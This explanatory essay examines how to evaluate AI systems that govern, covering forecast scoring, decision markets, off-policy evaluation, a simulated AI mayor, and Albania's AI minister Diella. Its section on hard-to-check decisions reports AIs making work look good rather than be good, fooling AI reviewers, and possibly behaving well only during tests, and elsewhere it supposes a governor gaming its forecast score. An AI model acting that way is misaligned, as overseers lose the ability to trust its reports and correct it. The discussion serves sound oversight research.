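*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic is committed to preserving model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a retired model need not be lost. Officials could in theory bring back an AI governor after its policies had succeeded, but by then it would probably be badly out of date. Judging its record that late would be useful mainly if officials also learned something about the version then in office.

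### Does a good record pass to the next version?

Engineers face the same question when they change a self-driving car. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) note that assessors often count either all of the car's earlier safe driving or none of it. The paper calculates how much of it a cautious assessor should count.

In their example, a car has driven safely through a city's winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer conditions there are no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. Adding more winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. The example changes only the driving conditions, and the researchers leave changes to the car's software for future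 work.

Although a newer version is often better, it can be a mistake to assume that it deserves at least its predecessor's reputation. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that assessors who start from their beliefs about the old software can become too confident in the new software after testing, even if they are certain that it is more reliable.

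A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old version of an AI governor makes a serious mistake in either 1% or 50% of months, and evaluators think the two rates are equally likely. The developer then fixes the worst faults, which would lower a 50% rate to 2% but leave a 1% rate unchanged. The new version then goes ten months without a serious mistake.

The update made the governor safer, but it also made the remaining faults harder to detect, because the higher possible rate is now 2% instead of 50%, and a governor with a 2% rate would usually last ten months. Even after ten months, there is still about a 47% chance that the new version has the higher rate. An evaluator who still assumes the old version's two possible rates will be almost certain that the true rate is 1%, since a governor with a 50% rate would hardly ever last that long.

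Machine learning makes the problem worse because engineers often can't tell what an update has changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier versions of such software probably can't support claims about a new version's reliability, because people can't explain how the models work. That seems too strict if the update is minor and the two versions behave almost identically in extensive tests, but it is a sensible starting point for a newly trained model.

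The best reason to let a new version inherit its predecessor's record would be evidence that past records have predicted how later versions performed. Officials could run old and new versions side by side in randomly chosen towns and compare quick results, such as permit delays. After a dozen releases, which would take a few years at the current pace, they could estimate how closely one version's performance predicts the next one's. This would only work for outcomes that arrive quickly, so it wouldn't show whether two versions are equally good at investing for the next generation of people.

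Evaluators could also attribute the record to the developer, much as voters judge a party after its leader changes. This would let them combine results from many short-lived versions, but it would never fully settle how good the next version is. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of one point across all versions, and the skills of any two versions from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5. Even if evaluators knew that a developer's many earlier versions had averaged one point better than a typical governor, the next version would still have about an 8% chance of being worse than typical.

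If an AI governor's good record carries over to new versions, its bad record must too. Otherwise a developer could claim credit for an old version's successes and dismiss its failures as fixed by the latest update. Evaluators would also need to know which version made each decision. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend logging the software version with every decision where possible. They show that records with too little detail can make assessors dangerously overconfident in a system's safety, even when they try to use those records cautiously.

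They also describe an approach by Bishop and colleagues in which an operator uses a self-driving car only a little at first, then more as its record of safe driving justifies more confidence. Officials could do the same with each new version of an AI governor, starting it with less authority than its predecessor had and restoring the rest faster if the two versions had behaved alike in tests. If a new version came out every two months, though, the governor might never regain full authority before the next one arrived. To avoid this, officials would have to skip most releases and accept a governor that was no longer the best model available.

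## Can an AI governor be graded on its decisions instead of its results?

Results can take decades and depend partly on luck, but evaluators can examine a decision on the day an AI governor makes it. They can ask what it knew, which options it considered and how likely it thought each result was. There is some reason to think this could work, since skill was easier to detect from trades than from returns in Kothari and Warner's simulated investment funds.

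### When a good decision turns out badly

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate.

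The students gave the same decision by the doctor an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Each student rated both versions, with other cases in between, which probably weakened the effect because many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

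In another experiment, 40 people rated choices between simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. One man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. His choice scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200 instead, his choice scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. People marked him down for missing a prize he could not have foreseen.

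*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died. Unlike the students, most of these people thought outcomes should count. Only 44 disagreed, and they showed the bias too. Telling voters to ignore luck may therefore not help much, since many don't accept that they should.

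Those voters sometimes have a point. Baron and Hershey explain that an outcome is useful evidence about a decision when evaluators don't know what the decision-maker knew. A bridge collapse, for example, may mean that the engineers ignored a warning. An AI governor would often know far more than its evaluators, so its results would reveal something about its decisions. Officials could narrow this gap by making the governor record its information, options and probabilities before it acts, and having people grade that record before the results arrive. They would still have to check that the governor had left nothing important out.

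### Scoring forecasts

Evaluators can avoid some of these judgements by scoring the governor's probabilities, usually with the Brier score. For each forecast, they take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

Suppose an AI governor opens a bus route and makes three forecasts.

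| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route carries 5,000 passengers a day by June | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| The route goes over budget | 30% | Yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Traffic in the city centre gets worse | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The average is 0.18. Perfect forecasts would score 0, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

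The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If the governor believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it exaggerates and says 100%, its expected score is 0.30.

A governor could make hundreds of forecasts a year, which would provide much more information than one growth figure. Suppose it forecasts events that really have even odds and always assigns them a 50% probability, while a rival always assigns 35% or 65%. The rival's score will be worse by an average of 0.0225 per question, and the standard deviation of that gap is 0.15. By the formula used for growth, evaluators need about 350 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy governor could make that many in a year, whereas detecting a one-point effect on growth in a typical democracy takes 96 years.

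But one recession can upset dozens of forecasts at once. If the gaps on any two questions in the same year are correlated at just 0.01, the wait rises from one year to about four and a half years.

Accurate forecasts also don't make a good government. A governor might correctly predict that its policy will put a thousand people out of work, and adopt it anyway. It could also improve its score by forecasting what everyone already expects, or by delaying a bridge that it had said would open late. Independent officials should choose the questions, put the same ones to other forecasters, and be wary of questions whose outcomes the governor can control.

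### How well does AI forecast?

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems built by startups, and general models are about six months behind.

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AIs with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to Epoch AI, it draws questions from prediction markets and databases, and converts Brier scores into an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, equal to about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. The institute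 published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July, ahead of that projection.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so comparing them with today's AIs relies on a statistical adjustment. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points to another of the benchmark's leaderboards, where superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions.

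A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier. Luck could easily explain a gap that small, although people still took the top four individual places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament in August. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the agents.

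Governing depends more on conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Alexander's example is how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander's open questions include whether AI can make such forecasts well.

### The policies nobody adopted

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because most of the conditions never come true. Suppose an AI governor gives a tram line a 70% chance of cutting commuting times by a tenth and bus lanes a 40% chance, then builds the tram. Evaluators can score the 70%, but they will never learn whether the 40% was reasonable. If bus lanes had a 90% chance, the governor made the wrong choice without damaging its forecasting record. A governor that wanted the tram for some other reason could understate the bus lanes' chances at no risk to its score.

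Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson has long promoted, have the same weakness. People trade two contracts that pay out according to commuting times, one if the city builds the tram and the other if it builds bus lanes. Officials compare the prices and choose the option traders expect to work better, then cancel all trades in the other contract and return the money.

Cancelling trades makes manipulation cheap. A tram manufacturer could sell the bus-lane contract for far less than it is worth, which would make bus lanes look bad. If officials then chose the tram, the manufacturer would get its money back. Other traders would have little reason to correct the price, because they could profit only if the city built the bus lanes.

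Prices can mislead officials even when every trader is honest. If the city would build a tram only during a boom, when more people commute, traders will expect slower journeys in the years after a tram is built. The tram contract will then look bad because of the boom rather than the tram.

Officials can solve both problems by choosing partly by lottery. Suppose the lottery gives the market's favourite a 90% chance and the other option a 10% chance. Officials then multiply traders' gains and losses by one divided by the chance of the option drawn, which is 10 for the unlikely option and about 1.11 for the favourite. On average, traders gain as much from correcting the price of either option, because each option's chance times its multiplier equals 1. The tram manufacturer would face a tenfold loss one time in ten. Because the lottery takes place after trading ends, the state of the economy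 can't influence the draw.

Evaluators could score an AI governor's own forecasts in the same way. A single province could do this without a second governor, because the lottery is between policies rather than governors. But in a tenth of cases, the province would have to adopt the option that looked worse. If that option cost $1 million more on average, the lottery would cost an average of $100,000 per decision. That may be worth paying to learn how to run bus services, but a lottery should not decide whether to go to war.

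### Using officials' old decisions

Old records contain many choices that an AI governor would have made differently. Off-policy evaluation uses records of one decision-maker's choices to estimate how another would have done.

Suppose a tax office has records of 1,000 people who owed it money. Officials phoned 200 of them and sent letters to the other 800. An AI being considered for the job would phone all 1,000. Only the records of the 200 calls are evidence of how people respond to being phoned.

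Evaluators can't simply average those 200 if officials phoned some kinds of people more than others. They have to give each case a weight:

weight = chance that the AI would choose this option ÷ chance that the officials would choose it

estimated result = sum of (weight × result) ÷ number of cases

Here, a result is 1 if the person paid within a month and 0 otherwise.

| | People | Phoned | Paid after a call | Weight of each call |
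|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large debts | 500 | 150 | 60 | 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33 |
| Small debts | 500 | 50 | 40 | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 |

Half of the people who got a call paid, but officials mostly phoned people with large debts, who were less likely to pay. The weighted estimate of the share who would have paid if the AI had phoned everyone is (3.33 × 60 + 10 × 40) ÷ 1,000, or 60%, give or take about seven percentage points.

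The estimate is right only if the records contain everything that influenced the officials' choices. If officials tended to phone people who had sounded willing to pay, and didn't record how willing they sounded, the AI will look better than it should.

If officials had never phoned anyone with a small debt, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and we could not tell from the records how the AI would do with half of its cases. An AI governor's most valuable ideas may be ones that no official has tried, and this method can't grade them. It also works poorly for long plans, because the chances of officials choosing each step multiply. If officials would choose each step of a ten-step plan 20% of the time, they would follow the whole plan about once in ten million attempts.

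So off-policy evaluation is most useful for routine decisions between familiar options. Before any AI takes over, officials could prepare for this kind of evaluation by making such decisions partly at random for a few months and recording the probability of each option.

### An AI mayor in a simulated epidemic

A simulator can provide the missing counterfactual by running the same city through the same year under different governors. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, put a small language model, GPT-5 nano, in charge of a simulated city of a million people. Each week the AI mayor saw the number of new cases and chose how much to restrict businesses, from 0 to 100%. A full shutdown cut transmission by 80%. The researchers ran each version of the mayor in ten separate one-year simulations.

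Infections were about a third lower when the mayor's instructions included a paragraph on how epidemics grow and how restrictions slow them. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan also tried averaging the decisions of ten copies of the mayor. Averaging alone increased infections by about a third, but averaging with the added paragraph reduced them to about half their level under the original mayor.

In those runs, residents took precautions only when the mayor required them to. In another version of the city, residents became more careful as cases rose, and at 2,000 reported cases a day their caution alone halved transmission. The best mayor there reduced infections by only about a third, because residents' own caution was already preventing some of them. The same AI can therefore get a different grade depending on how a programmer thinks people behave.

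Economists have a related worry, known as the Lucas critique, about using old data to predict the effects of new policies. People adjust their behavior to a policy, so a pattern that held under the old policy may disappear under a new one. Residents might also respond differently to an AI mayor than to a human one, and there is no data yet on how.

The simulated mayor had an easier job than a real one would. It received perfect case counts, and the helpful paragraph correctly described how the simulated city worked. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan acknowledge both limitations. They measured infections but not the economic damage from restrictions, so a mayor that closed every business all year would have scored very well. The experiment also had no human mayors to compare with the AI.

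Simulators are probably better at exposing bad governors than at certifying good ones. Averaging ten copies of an AI can make its decisions worse, and it is much better for officials to learn this in a simulated city than in a real one.

### Testing AI on past policies

Evaluators can ask an AI to predict what a past policy did and compare its answer with what happened. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from 1,233 laws, regulations and similar measures, mostly about AI. The AI has to predict whether each measure was adopted, which of 34 kinds of people and organisations it affected, and whether it helped or harmed them.

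At its best, the AI predicted adoption only slightly better than a simple rule. Le and colleagues scored it by averaging its accuracy on measures that passed and its accuracy on measures that failed, so guessing would score 0.5. The AI scored 0.80 from the text of a measure alone, and 0.89 when it was also given information about earlier events. A rule based only on where the measure came from scored 0.86.

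Predicting who gains and who loses is closer to what a governor needs to do. A single AI that considered everyone affected at once scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Separate AIs that each played one of the affected parties scored 0.65, or 0.70 if they could talk to each other. These scores cover only the direction of an effect, but a governor also needs to know its size. People set the correct answers by reading the evidence and deciding who had been helped or harmed. If they credited a policy with something that would have happened anyway, an AI that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

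*Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) tests whether a simulator can predict how people will exploit or evade a policy. The test compares the simulator's answers with hand-coded judgements about 96 cases, not with what people did, so a high score is weak evidence that the simulator can predict real behaviour.

A more basic problem is that a recent model's training data may include how a policy turned out, in which case the test measures the model's memory. Le and colleagues therefore relied mainly on an old model whose training data ended in September 2021, and tested it on measures from 2024 onwards. That model can't have memorized the outcomes, but its results reveal little about current AI. Measures recent enough to test a newer model often have no final outcome yet, because a bill counts as failed only when the legislature's term ends. Le and colleagues found just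 three failures recent enough to use, too few for a proper test, so they have saved 68 predictions to score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, suggests filtering the training data, or training a new AI only on data from before an early date. Officials could then give it the information available in, say, 2005 and ask it to govern through the financial crisis. The test would be expensive and would grade a different AI from the one that would govern. The AI's choices would also soon differ from those of the real governments, and history doesn't show what would have happened next.

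### Decisions that are hard to check

People may not be able to tell whether some decisions are good, even with plenty of time. Greenblatt is most concerned about work that is roughly as hard to check as to do. Experts might need months or years to review an AI project that would have taken people several years and that depends on difficult conceptual judgements. Greenblatt is writing about AIs that do safety research and decide how to manage the risks of more powerful AI, but an AI governor that redesigned a country's constitution would raise the same difficulty.

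*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes safety research tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding more reviewers wouldn't help much, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

An AI trained on people's approval may learn to produce work they approve of even when it is wrong in ways they don't notice. Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) reports signs of this. In Greenblatt's experience, AIs were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work was hard to check. Asking another AI to review the work helped, but the reviewers were sometimes fooled even when they knew exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Attempts that involved cheating tended to achieve less but look better than those that didn't.

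This evidence is mostly one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on similar work. But Greenblatt thought it was very likely to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, which probably include many of a governor's most important decisions. Evaluators should therefore give a policy paper little credit for being persuasive.

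Many government decisions are hard to check when they are made but easier to check later. An expert may be unable to say whether a plan to attract factories is sound, but two years later it will be clear whether the factories came. Waiting for the result, however, lets luck and outcome bias affect the grade again, since factories may come to a province with a bad plan. The governor can reduce this problem by breaking its plan into dozens of forecasts at the start, such as which firms will visit and what they will ask for.

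With other decisions, it never becomes clear whether they were right. Fifty years after a country adopts a constitution, historians may still disagree about whether it gave the courts too much power. And if a decision can't be reversed, finding out later that it was a mistake is of limited use.

### Can people grade reasoning better than their own?

Evaluators can grade some aspects of an AI governor's decisions. Someone who couldn't design a tax reform may still notice that a proposed one counts the same revenue twice. It is much harder to notice that a plan has overlooked an important consideration, because the evaluator has to think of that consideration first.

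Greenblatt suggests testing AIs in fields where people can check the answers, in the hope that good judgement there carries over. Forecasting is promising because it needs some of the same strategic judgement as governing, and people eventually learn the answers. The test is more informative if nobody has trained the AI specifically to forecast, because then it can't rely on a narrow forecasting skill.

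Greenblatt also proposes varying the quality of supervision. Developers could train one AI with feedback from junior officials and another with feedback from experts, then have the experts grade both on difficult work. If the two do equally well, the first AI's good conduct probably doesn't depend on how much its supervisors can see. If the first AI does well only where a junior official would have caught a mistake, people should expect similar trouble when an AI does work that even experts can't check. Greenblatt assumes throughout that other methods have already ruled out AIs that deliberately behave well during tests.

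Evaluators also need to find out how good they are at checking. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says this requires tasks that come from the real world, are too difficult for people to evaluate unaided, and have known answers. Such tasks are hard to find, because if people can't evaluate the work, it is unclear where the known answers would come from.

One partial solution is for officials to plant errors in an AI governor's plans before people review them. Suppose they plant 20 errors, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 genuine errors. If the reviewers caught the same 60% of genuine errors as of planted ones, the plans contained 15 genuine errors and the reviewers missed 6. That estimate is too low if the governor's own mistakes are subtler than any officials can think to plant, which becomes more likely as the governor gets smarter.

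## How should credit be divided when humans and AI govern together?

People who review an AI governor's plans also change some of them, so the results are partly their doing. Suppose an AI governor runs a province's hospitals in the first stage of a handover. A human council tells it to shorten waiting times, the hospitals supply its data, a minister can veto its proposals, and managers carry out whatever the minister approves. If waiting times fall, the AI may have planned well, or the managers may have quietly corrected a bad plan. If they rise, the AI may have planned badly, a hospital may have sent it the wrong number of beds, or the minister may have vetoed the one proposal that would have worked.

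### Albania's AI minister

Albania was the first country to call an AI system a minister. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the title to Diella, which had started that January as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. Rama wanted it to end corruption in public procurement. Diella would oversee every procurement contract, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", as DW reported in *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Earlier that year, he had expected AI to power 95% of the procurement process and the system to be fully operational by the end of 2026, according to Tirfax News.

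That deadline has almost arrived, and the government hasn't built the system. In July 2026, Rama told civil servants that testing should start in mid-2027 and full operation in 2028, according to a transcript from the Albanian Government (2026). On 17 November, he said work on building it was ready to begin, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He had said much the same at a government press conference earlier in the year, after experts drafted 450 pages of technical specifications and the World Bank raised no objection to them.

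In practice, Diella helps people apply for government services online, according to Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the European Movement Albania, Brojka (2026) says Diella's procurement role has so far been political communication, and expects the government to buy a different AI system for tenders. If it does, Diella's record as a chatbot will be a poor guide to how that system performs.

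Rama said in another government speech that a human commission will choose the winners of tenders even when the system is finished, using information Diella provides. He wants Diella to collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registries, help write technical specifications, calculate spending limits and evaluate bids. In November, he repeated that people would still decide and that losing bidders could check the process by hand (Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*). He also announced a second avatar, Gjon, to handle some of the work.

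If the commission nearly always picks the company that Diella ranks first, it will resemble Kokotajlo's child king, with Diella as the vizier.

### Other reasons for cleaner tenders

The government has published some encouraging figures on procurement. The number of bidders in the table comes from the earlier press conference, and the other figures come from Rama's November speech. SIGMA assesses procurement systems for the European Commission.

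| Measure | Albania | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without open competition | 2.4% in 2025 | 31% in Albania in 2012 |
| Contracts with a single bidder | 23% | 32.3% in the EU |
| Average number of bidders | 3.7 | 3.2 in the EU |
| Contracts won by small and medium-sized firms | 93% | 46% in the EU |
| SIGMA score | 81 out of 100 | Highest in the region |

None of these figures measures Diella's effect. The fall from 31% to 2.4% took 13 years, and Diella existed only in the last of them, as a chatbot. Rama presented the figures as the product of earlier reforms. The EU comparisons show how Albania differs from other countries, not how it has changed, and Rama acknowledged that the EU's economy has a different structure.

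The figures also mostly measure competition, and a rigged tender can look competitive. If three companies bid for a road and two have agreed to lose, the tender still counts as having three bidders. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. In August, the agency's director and deputy director had been charged but not indicted, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The allegations did not concern Diella's development.

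If corruption falls over the next few years, Diella will be one of several possible causes. The government has moved tenders from ministries to a specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, which gets advice from the United Nations. It has also trained procurement staff and changed the law to match EU rules. Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, and *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate* (European Western Balkans, 2026) reports that the country's preparations improved in most of the 33 negotiating chapters over the past year.

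Fear of prison may matter more than any of this. SPAK, a special prosecution unit, has arrested a former president and the mayor of Tirana. In October 2025, it announced the indictment of the deputy prime minister over tenders for a €190 million tunnel project, according to International IDEA's *Albania* (2025). If officials stop taking bribes because they fear prosecution, Diella will look effective even though SPAK caused the change.

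Some people have already given Diella credit. Koha reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations found that the AI ministry had improved the efficiency and impartiality of decisions on tenders. If that summary is accurate, the experts credited a system that did not yet exist.

Once the system is ready, Albania could learn more by drawing lots to decide which local councils get the AI first, choosing among those that let the Central Purchasing Operator run their tenders, which is optional. The early and late groups would have the same prosecutors, laws and purchasing body. Evaluators would also need a measure of corruption that doesn't come from the AI, such as independent audits of randomly chosen contracts. The number of prosecutions would be a poor measure, because a more active prosecutor can bring more cases even while corruption is falling.

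### Splitting a joint result

A well-run trial could show how much the AI adds to what people do, but some people will still want to know how much of the total to credit to the AI and how much to the people. The best-known rule for dividing a joint result is the Shapley value. Evaluators suppose that the contributors join one at a time, and credit each with the amount the total rises when it joins, averaged over every possible order.

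Suppose the human officials in the hospital example could cut the average wait by 2 days on their own, the AI could cut it by 4 days on its own, and together they cut it by 9 days.

| Who joins first | Credit to the humans | Credit to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| AI | 9 − 4 = 5 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Each side gets what it could have achieved alone, plus half of the 3 extra days that only the combination produces. The extra days are split equally because neither side can produce any of them without the other, and this rule gives contributors who make the same difference the same share. Evaluators could instead divide all 9 days in proportion to what each side would achieve alone, which would give the humans 3 and the AI 6. The choice between these rules is a convention, because no fact about the hospitals could show which is right.

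The shares also depend on how evaluators count the contributors. Suppose they treat the council and the civil service as separate, and neither can contribute anything without the other. The AI's share then falls from 5.5 days to 5, although nothing has changed in the hospitals.

A more serious problem is that evaluators observe only the joint result of 9 days. They have to estimate the 2 days the humans would have achieved alone and the 4 days the AI would have achieved alone. If the AI could achieve nothing without people to carry out its plans, its figure would be 0 instead of 4, and the shares would swap, giving the humans 5.5 days and the AI 3.5. The humans' figure depends on whether officials are assumed to still have the AI's advice, because they would achieve more with it. With five contributors, such as a council, a data office, a minister, a group of managers and an AI, there are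 31 possible combinations, and evaluators observe the result of only one.

Even correct shares would be the wrong basis for deciding whether the AI should govern alone. The AI's share is 5.5 of the 9 days, but if the humans left, the improvement would shrink to 4. Officials deciding whether to keep the AI should compare the 9 days with the 2 that the humans would achieve alone, while those considering removing the humans should compare it with the AI's 4. The Shapley value might be more useful for deciding how much to pay the AI's developer.

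### What a veto does to the record

People are more likely to give up one power at a time than to leave government all at once, and the veto is an obvious one to give up. Suppose an AI governor makes 100 proposals in a year. The minister vetoes ten, which neither save nor cost anything, and the other 90 save the province $1 million each.

| What the minister blocks | Effect each blocked proposal would have had | Recorded saving | Saving without the veto |
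|---|---|---|---|
| The ten worst proposals | Cost of $5 million | $90 million | $40 million |
| The ten best proposals | Saving of $5 million | $90 million | $140 million |

The recorded saving is the same in both cases. In the first, it is more than twice what the AI would have achieved unsupervised. In the second, it is about a third too low. If v is the share of proposals that people veto, then:

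average without the veto = (1 − v) × average of approved proposals + v × average of vetoed proposals

The ordinary record contains everything in this formula except the last average. That average can matter even when vetoes are rare. If the minister vetoed one proposal in 100, and that proposal would have cost $99 million, it would have cancelled out the savings from the other 99.

Real officials probably block some good proposals as well as some bad ones. They should catch many obviously bad ones, but they may also reject unfamiliar ones, which could include the AI's best ideas. Evaluators shouldn't assume that the harm and the progress these vetoes prevent roughly cancel out, although they could.

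A veto can also change what the AI proposes. If the minister always rejects tax rises, the AI may learn to stop suggesting them. The veto rate would then fall to almost zero, and the minister would seem to agree with everything, even though the veto was still shaping policy. Without the veto, the AI might propose tax rises again, and its record would contain little evidence of how good those proposals would be.

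### Testing the vetoes

Officials could log every proposal, with the AI's forecast of its results, before anyone decides on it. They would then add the human response, the reason for it and what the government did. If a minister amended a proposal, the log would need both versions. It would also need early drafts, because an official could persuade the AI to drop an idea before it became a formal proposal.

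Rama has promised that every step of Albania's procurement process will be auditable. An audit trail could show how often the commission chose a company other than the one Diella ranked first, but not whether the rejected company would have built a better road.

To find out what vetoed proposals would have done, officials could let a lottery override a few vetoes on low-stakes matters, such as changes to bus timetables. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 small proposals in a year. Officials approve 900, which save $1,000 each on average. They veto 100, and a lottery allows 20 of those to go ahead anyway. These 20 lose $2,000 each on average. Because chance selected them, they can stand in for all 100, much as rare choices get extra weight in off-policy evaluation. The AI's average without the veto would therefore be:

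0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $2,000 = $700

The approved proposals alone would have given an estimate of $1,000. If the results of individual proposals have a standard deviation of $2,000, the $700 estimate is accurate to within about $150.

The same lottery can be used to judge the officials. In this example, vetoing all 100 proposals would save $200,000 a year. If reviewing the 1,000 proposals cost more than that, the government could reasonably drop the veto for decisions of this kind. If the 20 proposals had turned out well, the vetoes would have been doing harm, and the case for dropping them would be even stronger. The lottery's results are better evidence for the next stage of a handover than the AI's overall record, because they measure the effect of the power people are considering giving up.

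Officials would have to decide which subjects to exclude from the lottery before they saw any proposals. Otherwise they would be tempted to exempt the vetoes they cared about most, and the lottery would test only the trivial ones. Officials who knew that some of their vetoes wouldn't count might also review proposals less carefully, or veto more to compensate.

A lottery shouldn't override a veto on closing a hospital or sending troops abroad, so the vetoes that matter most would remain untested.

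Tenders need a different design too, because awarding a contract by lottery to a company the commission had rejected would be unfair. Albania could instead ask commission members to score a random sample of bids before seeing Diella's assessment and again afterwards. That would show how often the assessment changed their scores, and auditors could later check which set of scores was more accurate about the companies that won.

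### Who takes the blame?

People also have reasons to misreport who did what. A minister can take credit for a joint government's successes and blame the AI for its failures, and the AI's developer can do the opposite. Suppose Albania's new system recommends a company that then overcharges for a road. The commission could blame Diella's assessment, the developers could blame errors in the public registries, the registries' staff could blame the company for filing false documents, and all of them might be partly right.

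Albania's amendments allowing AI in procurement don't specify which institution is liable when something goes wrong, as Brojka points out. The decree that created Rama's cabinet did make him responsible for Diella's establishment and functioning. But the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albania's laws don't define who is legally accountable for an AI's actions, and that no algorithm can be accountable to citizens the way a minister is.

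Making Prime Minister Rama answer for Diella's mistakes would give voters someone to remove, but it wouldn't show what caused those mistakes. If a registry supplied a false tax record, Rama might be responsible for the outcome even though neither he nor Diella could have prevented it. Evaluators therefore need to keep legal responsibility separate from the governor effect.

The rules for assigning blame can also change what officials do. If officials get all the blame when they wrongly override the AI but very little when they wrongly follow it, their safest course is to approve everything. The record will then be close to what the AI would achieve unsupervised, but the public will think someone is checking it. If officials instead get the blame for every AI mistake they let through, they will tend to veto anything unusual, and the AI will build up a record of safe, routine decisions. The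 same AI could therefore look more cautious in one province than in another because the two treat their civil servants differently.

A log would make false claims harder to sustain. If it shows that the AI warned of a flood and the minister rejected its plan for higher walls, the minister can't easily blame the AI when the flood comes. But this works only if someone independent keeps the log and neither the minister nor the developer can alter it.

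### When people can no longer do the job

A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed wants Albanian officials to have more training, partly so that they don't lose their knowledge by using AI without questioning it. Albania's safeguards rely on that knowledge, because the commission is supposed to make the final decision and anyone with a complaint is supposed to be able to check the process by hand. If Diella prepares the documents and evaluates the bids for ten years, few people may still know how to do either.

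This loss of skill would also distort the AI's record. In the hospital example, officials could cut the average wait by 2 days alone and by 9 with the AI. Suppose that after ten years they can no longer plan without it, so alone they would cut nothing. They also catch fewer of its mistakes, so together they now cut only 8 days. The AI's Shapley share rises from 5.5 days to 6, and the difference between having the AI and not having it rises from 7 days to 8. Both measures give the AI more credit, even though patients wait longer and the AI is no better than before.

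Officials deciding whether to switch off the AI tomorrow need to know that they would lose 8 days by doing so, because the people who could once manage without it have lost the skill. But that figure would greatly overstate what the province gained by adopting the AI ten years earlier. Evaluators should record how well people do the job before the AI is introduced, although that record will gradually go out of date.

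Governments could preserve human skill and a basis for comparison by giving some of the work to people who don't use the AI. Albania runs thousands of procurements a year. If a lottery sent one in 20 to an all-human team, evaluators would have at least a hundred human-run tenders a year to compare with the rest, under the same laws and prosecutors. The drawback is that the human-run tenders would probably be slower, and some might be worse.

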